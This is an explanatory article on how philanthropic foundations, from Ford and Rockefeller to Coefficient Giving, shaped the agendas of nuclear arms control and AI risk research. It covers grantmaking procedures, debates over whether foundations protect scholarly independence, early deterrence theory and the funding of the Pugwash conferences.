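# How philanthropic foundations shaped the agendas of nuclear and AI risk research

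## What a foundation is and how its grants can set a research agenda

Philanthropic foundations are private bodies that give away money for public purposes. Foundations and a few rich individuals have paid for much of the independent research on nuclear war since 1946, and on severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2000. Their grants funded university centres, student training and meetings between scientists from rival countries, though in some years the grants stopped. Historians and political scientists disagree about how the money affected the research. It may have freed scholars to study subjects that governments and companies would rather ignore, or it may have drawn them towards conclusions acceptable to people in power.

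### Who decides inside a foundation

Under US tax law, every tax-exempt charity counts as a private foundation unless it belongs to an excepted class, such as hospitals, universities and organisations with broad public support. A private foundation is typically funded by one fortune. It must file a public return each year, strictly limit its financial dealings with its donors, limit its stake in any private business, and spend a minimum on charitable purposes. For a foundation that only makes grants, Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation Rules* gives that minimum as 5% of investment assets, including reasonable administrative costs. A foundation with $1 billion invested must therefore spend about $50 million a year. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, the penalty for falling short is 30% of the undistributed money, and a further 100% if the foundation does not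 make up the difference within 90 days of a notice. The law requires a foundation to keep spending but lets it choose almost freely which subjects to fund.

In everyday use, "foundation" also covers organisations that give away a living donor's money. One example is Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI risk research, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its staff work for a limited liability company that, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to partners such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carry out legal checks and send the money. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leadership conditionally approved have gone through, so in practice the leadership decides which grants are made.

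The donor sets a foundation's purpose and may stay on to steer it. A board of trustees holds formal authority. Programme officers, the employees who find, judge and recommend grants in one area, do most of the reading and talking. The balance of influence among them varies widely. According to the guide *Grantmaking Decisions*, the board's sign-off is mostly a formality in some foundations, while in others the trustees research applicants themselves or follow an impulse.

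Inderjeet Parmar (2015), in *The "Big 3" Foundations and American Global Power*, places the power of the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations with their boards, whose members came from Ivy League universities, prestigious law firms, large corporations and the State Department. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, gave its programme officers some latitude. Helen Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, describes a rule that senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting a grant if they knew more about it. The officer could give away the last 10% after some basic checks. This latitude was limited, because senior staff had already picked the subject and hired the officer.

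Government agencies and companies pay for far more research than foundations do, but they face pressures that foundations don't. An agency depends on a legislature for its budget and works under officials who may not welcome a study that finds fault with their policy, while a company answers to its owners and wants results it can use. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Foundations 20 viewpoints* presents foundations' freedom from these pressures as a reason for them to take on long-range and controversial questions, as the "venture capital" of philanthropy. Alan Pifer, president of the Carnegie Corporation, wrote in 1968 that no institution in American society had greater freedom. Capital Research Center's *Foundation Watch* quotes his remark as a sign that foundations answer only to themselves. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, the political theorist Rob Reich (2016)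 calls foundations "institutional oddities" because they have little accountability, receive generous tax subsidies, and follow a donor's preferences in perpetuity.

### The life of a grant

Coefficient Giving has described its procedure in unusual detail, so this section uses a grant for AI safety research as an example. The process begins long before anyone applies, when staff choose focus areas. According to Toner, they looked briefly at many subjects, studied the promising ones in more depth, and judged each by its importance, its neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others) and its tractability (how far extra effort could bring progress). Researchers in fields that the staff passed over go no further in the process.

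The next influence is the programme officer, whose own training affects what looks like good work. Jake Mendel, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient, was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* by MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. The field that a funder shapes therefore also supplies the people who choose the funder's grants.

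A foundation can turn its strategy into research questions by issuing a call for proposals. In Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, issued in 2025, the staff offered roughly $40 million over five months for work on topics they had chosen with their technical advisers. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (request for proposals) lists 21 research areas, and the staff wrote eligibility criteria and example projects for each. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Researchers new to the subject could apply, and Coefficient Giving advises them to start with the section on why it selected these research directions. Funders probably spread their priorities most widely through such calls, since a list of fundable questions may influence people who never receive a grant. Outsiders can also influence what a call includes, as MATS says that drafting one involves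 long literature reviews and gathering opinions from many people outside the organisation.

However, open calls are the exception. Coefficient Giving's staff identify most grantees directly, and its farm animal welfare team warns in *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* that it seldom funds unsolicited proposals unless they closely fit its strategic priorities.

Selection then takes several rounds. An investigator talks to the possible grantee and asks senior colleagues to agree that the idea deserves a closer look. A fuller investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, after which the investigator writes up the case for senior leadership to approve. The funder's priorities can affect both who receives a grant and what the project covers. Toner says the staff favoured people or organisations that stood out as "especially competent and/or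 aligned with our values", and that with a strong enough candidate they did not want to worry much about whether the idea itself looked strong. Staff may also discuss which of several versions of a project they would rather fund, and they sometimes ask for a narrower focus after internal discussion. At the MacArthur Foundation, for decades a large funder of nuclear research, applicants do more of the writing and submit a full proposal. The programme officer analyses it for the foundation's leadership, and some grants need the board's approval.

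Coefficient supervises its grants lightly once it has paid them. By default it asks for no formal written reports, and an investigator typically checks in every six months about progress and problems. It has more influence at renewal, when staff investigate again and ask what the grantee has achieved. In the farm animal welfare programme, applicants for renewal must show progress towards the previous grant's goals and propose new ones for the next two years. If the team declines to renew, it often pays for one more year to ease the transition, though it does not guarantee this. A centre whose salaries depend on a two-year grant therefore has good reason to choose goals that its funder will count as success.

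No one in this sequence tells a researcher what to conclude. Parmar accepts that foundations don't need to, and that scholars would reject open interference. In his account, foundations exert control by refusing to fund certain topics: "Scholars quickly learn what topics will not be funded." He cites the British political scientist Harold Laski, who wrote in 1930 that foundations "have only to indicate the immediate direction of their minds" for universities to follow. Funding choices can also change a field without changing any researcher's views, if the researchers whose approach a funder prefers are the ones who can afford to continue.

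### Five levers

A funder can affect a research agenda by founding institutions, paying for training, convening people, specifying questions, and leaving.

Field-building grants aim to create a lasting community of researchers, not only single results. They may pay for a new university centre or think tank, which goes on hiring, teaching and publishing for decades. Parmar's *Foundation Networks and American Hegemony* credits the Yale Institute of International Studies, which had Rockefeller support, with helping to make power politics the dominant approach in the postwar American study of international relations. Grants may also fund fellowships for doctoral students and young researchers, which affect who will hold posts in the field twenty years later. Others fund meetings between people who would otherwise work apart. Amir Pasic's *Foundations In Security* describes a consortium, funded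 by the Carnegie Corporation, in which scholars and policy analysts worked out proposals for cooperation between national armed forces.

The 21 research areas are an example of specifying questions. A funder's exit can matter as much as any grant, because a field grows to the size its income supports. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the projects already submitted than it had planned.

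### What the two fields study

In nuclear risk research, physicists, political scientists and historians study how nuclear weapons might come to be used, whether by decision, escalation, accident or theft, and what would make that less likely or less destructive. The field has long been divided between disarmament, which means reducing or abolishing the weapons, and arms control, which means agreeing on limits that make war less likely or less destructive while both sides keep their weapons. Supporters of arms control usually take deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation) for granted and aim for strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first. For them, moving missiles from vulnerable silos to submarines that an enemy cannot find may be an improvement even if the number of warheads stays the same, though supporters of disarmament would see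 little progress in it. A foundation that funds only one of these two kinds of study has therefore taken a position on whether the world should manage nuclear deterrence or end it.

AI risk research covers severe harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment, the technical work of making such systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and AI policy, which concerns the laws, institutions and company rules that govern them. An alignment researcher might look for a training method that stops a model from deceiving its users, while a policy researcher might ask what a government should require of a company that lacks such a method. Both rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous.

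The funder's own categories follow a similar division. It issued a call for policy work as well as a technical one, and *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists the policy call's six subjects: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving excludes governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". This would probably exclude a study of bias in hiring software, though many scholars would call that AI policy too. To some extent, then, the field's largest funder has determined what counts as part of the field.

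### Independence or consent

The Treasury Department (1965) supported the favourable view of foundations. It surveyed about 1,300 of them after congressional committees asked for an inquiry into tax abuses, and found that most behaved properly. It argued that private philanthropy could try new ventures, dissent from prevailing attitudes and act quickly. Foundations could also move money between causes, because they often had no fixed programmes to maintain. The department considered the complaint that foundations were dangerous concentrations of economic and social power, but judged that, for the time being, foundations were addressing it themselves.

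Reich later defended this view on democratic grounds, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). His pluralism argument is that many private donors, each with a different idea of the public good, weaken government orthodoxy. His discovery argument is that foundations can take risks over a longer period than businesses or elected officials can. A response to him, Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, points to long experiments that "impatient election and shareholder cycles may not tolerate". Research on a war that has not happened, or on a machine that nobody has yet built, is an obvious candidate for such long-term funding. Pasic, writing for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, adds that foundations can care about people regardless of borders and so offset the national focus of officials, though this claim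 deserves some discount because it comes from a foundation.

Parmar's book *Foundations of the American Century* (2012) is the main statement of the opposing view. He argues that Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller helped to build American hegemony. He takes the term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, and it means the process by which a group, class or state uses persuasion and coercion to get others to "buy in" to its objectives. The foundations worked mainly by building networks. Grants, professional societies, conferences and journals gave scholars careers, and Parmar holds that as these scholars rose, radically different thinking became less and less likely. Such a network can become an epistemic community, a group of experts who share beliefs about a problem and to whom policymakers listen. Parmar takes up one version of that idea, in which officials and executives use the academics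 to give their policies scientific authority. Parmar and Yin (2021), in *American foundations, think tanks and the liberal international order*, describe foundations as "gatekeepers of ideas", and Parmar (2026), in *Liberal crisis machine*, extends the argument to the Hewlett Foundation. There he disagrees with Reich and with the historians Barry Karl and Stanley Katz, who thought American scholars were too independent-minded for grants to sway them easily.

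Some of his evidence is hard to explain away. When Ford commissioned Stanford University to survey Asian studies in 1951, Ford's staff wanted the survey to look like Stanford's idea. The Cornell scholar George Kahin was disturbed to learn that he should not identify his Indonesia research as a Ford project. However, these cases come from a programme closely tied to US policy in Asia, and they do not establish that foundations handled nuclear research the same way.

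Reviewers disputed the book's account of the foundations' motives and of the consequences of their work. The *Times Higher Education* review, *Foundations of the American Century* (2012), objected that the three foundations had supported scholars across a wide political spectrum, and that Parmar never seriously considered whether they backed liberal policies because they thought them good for the public. William Inboden, then at the University of Texas, granted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Conspiracy Philanthropy* (2012) that the foundations had worked closely with government to build elite networks, but denied that Parmar had shown any harm from it. He faulted Parmar for treating the rise of American power as though fascism and Soviet communism had posed no threat. Parmar replied that he alleged no conspiracy, and that similar schooling, careers and economic interests were enough to produce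 a common outlook. He also dismissed the quarrels between liberal and conservative foundations as a difference of style. His reply answers the charge of conspiracy but makes the theory hard to test, because almost any list of grants will fit if grants to radicals count as co-option and disputes among funders count as style.

A fair test needs evidence that is more likely under one reading than the other. Evidence for the independence reading would include grantees who reached conclusions that the government or the donor's own industry disliked and still had their grants renewed, and applicants who were refused by one foundation but regularly found another to pay them. Work that foundations supported years before officials or companies took an interest, and that later proved useful, would also favour this reading. Evidence for Parmar's reading would include files in which staff rejected or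 rewrote proposals along a consistent political line, projects that foundations started and presented as the scholars' own, and questions that every large funder avoided at the same time. Friendship between trustees and officials settles little, since both sides expect it. A board's sincerity also settles little, because a board can believe in the public good and still pay for a narrow range of questions.

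Historians of the Cold War can look for refusals and rewritten proposals in the foundations' archives, where Parmar found the Ford papers. The record on AI is thinner. Open Philanthropy listed almost all its grants in a public database, but by March 2017 it had stopped explaining each one in detail. A database of grants also leaves out the proposals that staff turned down and those that nobody bothered to write.

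## 1946–1963: Foundation money and the start of arms control as a research field

In 1946 most systematic study of nuclear war took place inside the US armed forces or under contract to them. By 1963 civilians had made it an academic subject with its own seminars and published literature, and several of its specialists were advising President Kennedy. The government paid for most of the research, some of it secret. Foundations spent far less, but they paid for things government contracts tended not to cover, such as a new home for a research group or a conference whose papers anyone could read.

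### RAND's loan and H. Rowan Gaither

The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep some of the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. RAND's *Our History* describes them as mathematicians and engineers "determined to develop a science of war". Their first task was to design a satellite in three weeks. RAND advised the Air Force on what to buy, which was awkward for a project run by an aircraft maker, and in 1948 it split from Douglas and became an independent non-profit organisation.

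The Ford Foundation helped the new organisation find the working capital it needed, but accounts of the sum differ. Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* describes an interest-free loan of $1 million plus a guarantee on a private bank loan. Another Philanthropy Roundtable account puts the loan and the guaranteed bank credit at $1 million together, and this lower total is safer to use. Ford expanded its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research. None of this money paid for a particular study. With Ford's help, the researchers no longer worked for a company that sold aircraft to the Air Force, which remained RAND's main client.

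H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, had ties to both the lender and the borrower. He chaired RAND's board and led the committee that advised the Ford Foundation on how to spend its fortune. The committee's proposals, in the Ford Foundation's *Gaither Report* (1949), included research for policymakers and support for economics and the social sciences. He later became the foundation's president and then its chairman. According to the history *Ford Foundation*, the foundation gave away $67,777,741 in 1954, when he was president, so the RAND loan was small by its standards. In 1957 he chaired a government panel whose secret report, also known as the Gaither Report, urged President Eisenhower to build more missiles and to protect the bomber force against surprise attack.

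These overlapping posts make it hard to regard Ford as an outsider to nuclear policy, though they don't show that Gaither influenced what RAND's analysts concluded. Ford also had reason to be careful. The encyclopedia article *The Ford Foundation* describes how anti-communist politicians attacked Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie during Gaither's tenure, and how Ford responded in 1956 by giving $550 million to "noncontroversial" recipients such as colleges and hospitals. The Soviet Union was publicly calling for disarmament in those years, so a large grant to study it would probably have looked riskier to Ford's trustees than a loan to an Air Force contractor.

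### Secret money in the universities

From Harry Truman's presidency into the 1960s, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for university research, though most students and staff did not know it. Much of this money went to Yale and Princeton. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the CIA helped fund the Center for International Studies in its early years, and the Ford Foundation also became a major supporter. The centre's director, the economist Max Millikan, had worked for the agency.

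Scholars also joined secret advisory panels. Anderson, Jackson and colleagues, a panel led by a retired Air Force general, gave a classified report to Nelson Rockefeller, then special assistant to Eisenhower. The panel included Millikan, Henry Kissinger (then at Harvard), a West Point professor and a Time Incorporated executive.

Secret funding makes it harder to judge what the foundations did. If the CIA and Ford both supported a centre, its published work can't be attributed to Ford's priorities alone, and readers at the time could not have known about the CIA's funding. MIT's move into nuclear questions also had internal causes. In 1958 Millikan headed a committee on the future of social science at MIT. According to the MIT Center for International Studies, the committee recommended new work on defence and arms control. In 1961 the centre took on William Kaufmann, an analyst from RAND.

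### Rockefeller, Princeton and the 1954 conference

Kaufmann had come to prominence at a centre that the Rockefeller Foundation helped rescue. In 1951 Yale's president objected that its international studies institute was doing work too close to policy. The director, Frederick Dunn, and five colleagues left for Princeton, where Rockefeller money helped them start again.

Bernard Brodie had argued at Yale in 1946 that the atomic bomb was the ultimate deterrent to war. Kaufmann took up the question of deterrence at Princeton in November 1954, after the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of "massive retaliation", which implied a nuclear response even to a local conventional attack. *Strange Stability*, by the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson (2025), recounts Kaufmann's objection that the threat was not credible. Soviet leaders would soon have thermonuclear weapons and might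 well doubt that Americans would lose New York to avenge West Berlin. Kaufmann wanted the United States to match its response to the attack, which meant more troops and tactical airpower.

The Princeton case gives some support to the view that foundations protect independent research. Rockefeller backed a group that its own university disliked, and a member of the group, Kaufmann, then criticised the government's main military policy. But he wanted more believable threats, and did not question whether the United States should rely on threats at all.

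Rockefeller's other important intervention was a conference on the theory of international politics, which Kenneth Thompson organised in Washington in May 1954. According to a review of Nicolas Guilhot's history *The Invention of International Relations Theory* (2012), the participants included Hans Morgenthau, Reinhold Niebuhr, Walter Lippmann and Paul Nitze. Most were realists, who saw international politics as a struggle for power and security among states with no authority above them. Dean Rusk, then the foundation's president, asked them to do some "sorting out of intellectual factors in our foreign policy" (quoted in Blatt, *Building a Theory for the Cold War*, 2015).

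Guilhot and his co-authors argue that realism did not arise spontaneously. According to the book description reprinted in Humanity's *The Invention of International Relations Theory*, the Rockefeller Foundation "deliberately triggered" the approach and was an early advocate of scholars who rejected the idea of a science of politics. "Triggered" seems too strong if it means that the foundation gave Morgenthau, Niebuhr and Lippmann their opinions, since all three had published well-known books before 1954. The claim is more convincing when applied to universities, because the foundation brought scattered writers together and asked them for a theory, which helped turn an outlook into something departments could teach.

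The conference also suggests that the large foundations did not work to a single plan. Rockefeller supported people who distrusted scientific methods in politics, while Ford had lent money to mathematicians who wanted a science of war. But few people in either group expected armed rivalry between states to end, and neither group would have given much encouragement to a scholar who did.

### Who paid for the work of 1960

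Arms control hardly existed as a research subject before the late 1950s. Members of discussion groups around Boston found almost nothing to read. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer and a science adviser to Eisenhower, wrote that even the classified literature contained little of substance, because little work had been done and not because it was secret. Only two graduate students registered for the economist Thomas Schelling's Harvard seminar on the subject in spring 1960, though fourteen enrolled the following year, according to Collier's *Harvard. Course Outline and Readings for Economics and National Security. Schelling, 1960*.

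Officials had also noticed the gap. In *Letter From Killian to Herter*, Killian told the Secretary of State that Eisenhower's science advisers wanted better technical studies after supporting talks in Geneva on nuclear tests and surprise attack. The State and Defense Departments had their own joint disarmament study, led by Charles Coolidge. *Letter From Gates to Herter* describes it as preparation for a ten-power conference.

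The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in the Boston area, did the most to fill the gap. According to Boyd (2022), in *Summer 2022 Bulletin*, it ran a project on the technical problems of arms limitation from 1958 to 1962, encouraged by members active in the Pugwash conferences between Western and Soviet scientists. In 1960 the Academy organised two separate efforts that later writers often treat as one because many of the same people took part in both.

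In 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published a special issue titled *Arms Control*. Its guest editor was Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Most of the contributors met some forty other specialists at a closed conference on 20 and 21 May to discuss drafts, and several rewrote their essays afterwards. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the project, and the editor in chief, Gerald Holton, thanked its president for a "quick and generous decision". The issue soon reached readers outside universities. According to the Academy's *Arms Control Projects*, Kennedy called it the "Bible" on its subject.

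The other effort was a summer study held at Endicott House, an MIT estate. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) lists Schelling, Brennan, Wiesner, the physicist Hans Bethe and Henry Rowen among the participants. Two books came out of it in 1961. *Strategy and arms control* (Schelling and Halperin, 1961) gave the field its standard definition of arms control, which covered any military cooperation between possible enemies that made war less likely, less destructive if it came, or cheaper to prepare for. *Arms reduction* (edited by Frisch, 1961) collected papers on cutting the weapons themselves. Both were published by the Twentieth Century Fund, a New York foundation that had long paid for books and conferences meant to improve public policy, according to the New York Public Library's *Century Foundation records*. The Fund is therefore the likeliest backer of the study, although the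 catalogue entries for the two books credit the discussions only to the Academy.

Ford's support was steadier. In the early 1960s it funded an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT professors. A letter in the Meselson Archive describes the two universities' joint faculty seminar, which met every other Monday night and expanded to cover strategy and alliance problems. John McNaughton, by then a Pentagon official, had been a member of the seminar. Ford also made grants to individual scholars such as Kissinger, according to The Harvard Crimson, but did not set up permanent university centres for the subject until 1973. In London it helped to launch the Institute for Strategic Studies in 1958, after British politicians, churchmen, officers and journalists had met at Brighton to discuss how to limit a nuclear war. In 1963 it began paying for a Soviet-American disarmament study under the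 Harvard chemist Paul Doty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*.

Other donors made smaller contributions. According to Engineering and Science's *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961), a Carnegie programme at the California Institute of Technology had been studying the prospects for arms control since the previous summer. The philanthropist Mary Lasker helped pay for a committee that wrote the pamphlet *1970 Without Arms Control*. In an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), she recalled that she did so because she worried the United States had fallen behind in advanced weapons research, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik seemed to show. The same circle produced the National Planning Association's *The Nth Country Problem And Arms Control* (1960), on the danger of more countries acquiring the bomb.

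### Two sides with 100 missiles each

Much of this work centered on strategic stability. A hypothetical example shows when a country gains by striking first and when it doesn't. Two hostile countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles.

Suppose each country keeps its 100 missiles at 20 open bases, five to a base, and a single warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a whole base. The attacker fires 40 missiles, two at each base. Each base has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of surviving both, so on average 0.2 of a base survives, which is one missile. The attacker still has 60. Now suppose each country puts every missile in its own concrete silo, and a warhead has only a 20% chance of destroying a silo. An attacker who fires all 100 missiles destroys 20 on average, leaving the victim with 80 and the attacker with none.

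The difference matters most in a crisis, when a leader suspects that the other side is about to attack. If the leader gives this a probability of *p*, and an attack would at worst land 100 missiles on the country's cities, then waiting means expecting up to 100*p* missiles. Striking first brings retaliation from whatever missiles survive, so it looks safer whenever fewer than 100*p* missiles would survive.

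| Where the missiles are | Fired in the first strike | Victim's missiles left | Attacker's missiles left | Striking first looks safer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 open bases | 40 | 1 | 60 | 1% |
| 100 silos | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Submarines that nobody can find | 0 (no targets) | 100 | 100 | never |

With open bases, a 2% suspicion is enough to favour an attack, and each leader knows that the other is making the same calculation. Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author, described how an accident could then start a war. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961), he thought one country might know that an explosion was accidental but have to act as if it were not, because its rival would expect retaliation and attack first. Silos and submarines give both sides time to find out what happened.

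The example leaves out fallout, warning systems and the fact that real leaders don't think in expected values, but it explains why the survival of forces became such a productive research question. Engineers could study how much blast a silo would withstand, physicists whether a submarine could be tracked, and political scientists which agreements would reduce the fear of surprise. In the autumn of 1960, Schelling believed that this revolution in thinking had barely started (*Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, 1960). He attributed much of the recent change to official interest in "measures to safeguard against surprise attack".

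The arithmetic also shows why abolition dropped out of the discussion. If both sides build 1,000 silos instead of 100, the threshold for striking first stays at 80%, because it depends on the share of missiles that survive rather than their number. A researcher who cares only about the threshold has no reason to prefer the smaller arsenals. On this view, complete disarmament even looks dangerous, because ten hidden missiles could be decisive against an opponent with none but would make little difference against one with 100 protected missiles. Halperin concluded that protected forces were probably a "safer defense against war" than total disarmament.

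This reasoning addresses one cause of war in detail and leaves out others. It takes the hostility between the two countries as given. It also leaves out the scale of the disaster if deterrence fails anyway, though in the stable cases 80 or 100 missiles are ready to hit the attacker's cities. A critic in The Harvard Crimson added in 1970 that the new doctrine did not cover conventional war, which left the nuclear powers free to impose their will on countries without nuclear weapons.

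### Adler's community of experts

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) is the best-known account of how these ideas reached governments. Adler argues that no leader had experienced a war between nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one depended on theories and models. Because these were technical, the people who could build them, whom he calls an epistemic community, had unusual influence. In his account, the US government adopted their ideas as a basis for negotiation, Soviet experts and officials gradually took them up, and the two countries built them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty restricted missile defences, which makes sense in the example because a country that can shoot down the surviving 80 has less reason to fear retaliation.

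Adler describes the experts as several factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals. Wilson's *Insiders and outsiders* (2014) similarly describes arms control emerging as local groups of disarmament advocates mixed with deterrence theorists. The experts disagreed even about stability. According to CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), strategic analysts wanted a fixed balance of deterrence, while Wiesner, who had trained in control systems, wanted comprehensive agreements that would keep correcting the arms race through feedback, roughly as a thermostat corrects room temperature.

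Wilson has since become more critical of the whole group. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he argues that its leading members represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, always favoured more weapons research, and used the idea of stability to defend policies they preferred for other reasons. He finds their case against disarmament "very convenient" for those institutions. That may well be true, but it does not refute the case, because verifying that a country has no hidden missiles is difficult whoever points it out. Adler's and Wilson's accounts are partly compatible, since experts can sincerely hold beliefs that benefit their employers.

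### Whether the foundations chose the idea

The order of events suggests that the foundations mostly backed people who already held these views. Wilson's *Strange Stability* traces the word "deterrence" to criminal law. Senator Brien McMahon, a former Justice Department lawyer, brought it into the nuclear debate in September 1951, when he called for thousands of atomic weapons. Analysts were also discussing how to protect retaliatory forces before they had a theory of stability. *Disarmament Discussed* (Grossman 1958) reports that Kissinger told a Harvard audience in October 1958 that he hadn't "faith enough" to hope for total disarmament. The Johnson Foundation and the Twentieth Century Fund became involved after all of this. Holton wrote that he could not have assembled papers of such quality a year earlier.

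The *Daedalus* issue also shows the grantees making the editorial decisions. Brennan drew up the list of contents with the editors and a board of specialists, most of them from Harvard and MIT. Holton restricted the authors to people working in the United States, partly because any treaty would have to satisfy US policy advisers and the Senate, and he acknowledged that this accounted for much of the issue's emphasis. Nearly all the contributors had worked closely with the government. The twenty essays included the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament, placed near the end under "Related Techniques and Issues". Nothing in Holton's account suggests that the Johnson Foundation asked for any of these choices.

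The foundations had more influence over who was in a position to write such essays. Rockefeller kept Dunn's group together, and Ford helped RAND become independent, years before there was a field called arms control. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the large foundations of the 1950s looked for expertise among academics, senior officials and business leaders. A programme officer searching in those circles would find Kaufmann or Schelling much more easily than a pacifist organiser. Having several funders did not correct this, because they kept supporting the same people. Brennan, for example, edited the issue that Johnson paid for, took part in the summer study, and in 1962 chaired the Soviet-American project that Ford soon supported. This pattern does not show that Ford or Rockefeller turned down disarmament proposals.

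Foundation money also can't explain why the analysts' version of stability did better than Wiesner's. The Johnson Foundation paid for the issue that carried both Schelling's essay on stabilising measures and Wiesner's on comprehensive systems. A likelier reason is that Wiesner's system needed a treaty, while the United States could protect its missiles without Soviet consent, and the Navy and the Air Force were already building the submarines and silos to do it.

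## 1955–1972: Who paid for Pugwash, and who set its agenda

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened the future of the human race and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger. It came with no money for a conference. The meetings that grew out of it, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, became the best-known early example of track-two diplomacy, or unofficial talks between private citizens of rival states, often with access to their governments. For their first few years the conferences depended heavily on money from one rich man, whose ideas the organisers came to reject.

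### A lodge in Nova Scotia

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, did most of the organising. Appeals to wealthy people in several countries brought in small contributions and refusals. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis offered to pay for everything if the conference met in Monte Carlo. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born steel and railway magnate living in Ohio, made the same offer on condition that it met at his lodge in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) reports that Russell's circle found both conditions unacceptable and planned to meet in New Delhi instead. When the Suez crisis of autumn 1956 made travel too uncertain, Russell went back to Eaton. He and Rotblat insisted that the conference stay separate from Eaton's other activities.

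The first Pugwash conference took place in July 1957, with participants from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. They called for an end to the arms race and a suspension of bomb tests. Official histories count twenty-two scientists, though these included a Harvard law professor and a psychiatrist. A twenty-third participant, the left-wing Australian physicist Eric Burhop, agreed to stay off the list so that the group would look more centrist.

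For Eaton, the scientists' meeting was one event in a series. Since 1955 he had been inviting scholars, diplomats and businessmen to the lodge to talk in private, speak as individuals and go boating between sessions. The scientists kept much of this format, which people later called the "Pugwash method".

By one count, Eaton paid in full for the first three scientists' conferences and helped with two more. Sachse's more detailed account divides the costs differently. Eaton alone paid for the first conference and the second, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in March 1958. Austrian public money made possible the third, in Kitzbühel and Vienna that September, and about a dozen donors gave $24,000 for the American participants' travel, including $10,000 from Eaton. The scientists held the fourth, near Vienna, without his help. In August 1959 they returned to his lodge for the fifth, and he again paid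 for everything.

He also supplied an office. His assistant, Betty Royon, ran the secretariat with her staff, and at Lac Beauport they processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and proceedings. Rotblat thought the fourth conference had been less effective than the others, probably because nobody had organised it properly.

### Eaton's programme and the scientists'

Eaton thought scientists were only part of the answer to nuclear weapons. He wanted philosophers, historians and theologians involved too, and in July 1957 he sponsored a resolution at an international humanist congress calling for a broader conference. When humanist and peace groups proposed a joint programme, the Pugwash committee offered to exchange a few delegates.

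Eaton's politics caused more trouble. He called for Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to be dismissed and for a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. On television in May 1958 he compared the Federal Bureau of Investigation to the Gestapo. In September 1959, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations, Eaton telegraphed the committee's members, urging them to endorse the proposal at once. Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who led the American group, thought immediate disarmament unrealistic. He replied that the conferences needed "self-restraint in public statements" if scientists from both sides were to keep coming.

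Rabinowitch had explained his reasoning to Rotblat in May 1959. Pugwash could try to rouse scientists and the public, in which case it didn't matter who found it respectable, or it could carry ideas between governments, for which it needed the trust of the "establishments". He thought the second aim much more important. For private meetings he wanted people like Amrom Katz of RAND, and he could do without Linus Pauling, the chemist and peace campaigner.

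This choice of purpose determined much of the agenda. Government advisers could safely discuss how to detect an underground explosion, but they might lose their access in Washington if they endorsed a Soviet disarmament plan. The scientists' 1958 Vienna declaration had already been cautious. It called for an end to war and the arms race, but made arms reduction conditional on a "climate of mutual trust" that did not yet exist.

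Soviet members saw less need for such caution. Royon's office sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. Most of the Western scientists who replied wanted small meetings on specific problems, while Soviet scientists overwhelmingly preferred large open conferences aimed at public opinion. But only 20% of the Western scientists answered, compared with 83% of the Soviet ones. When the committee discussed Eaton in June 1960, the Soviet chemist Alexander Topchiev told his colleagues they were exaggerating the problem.

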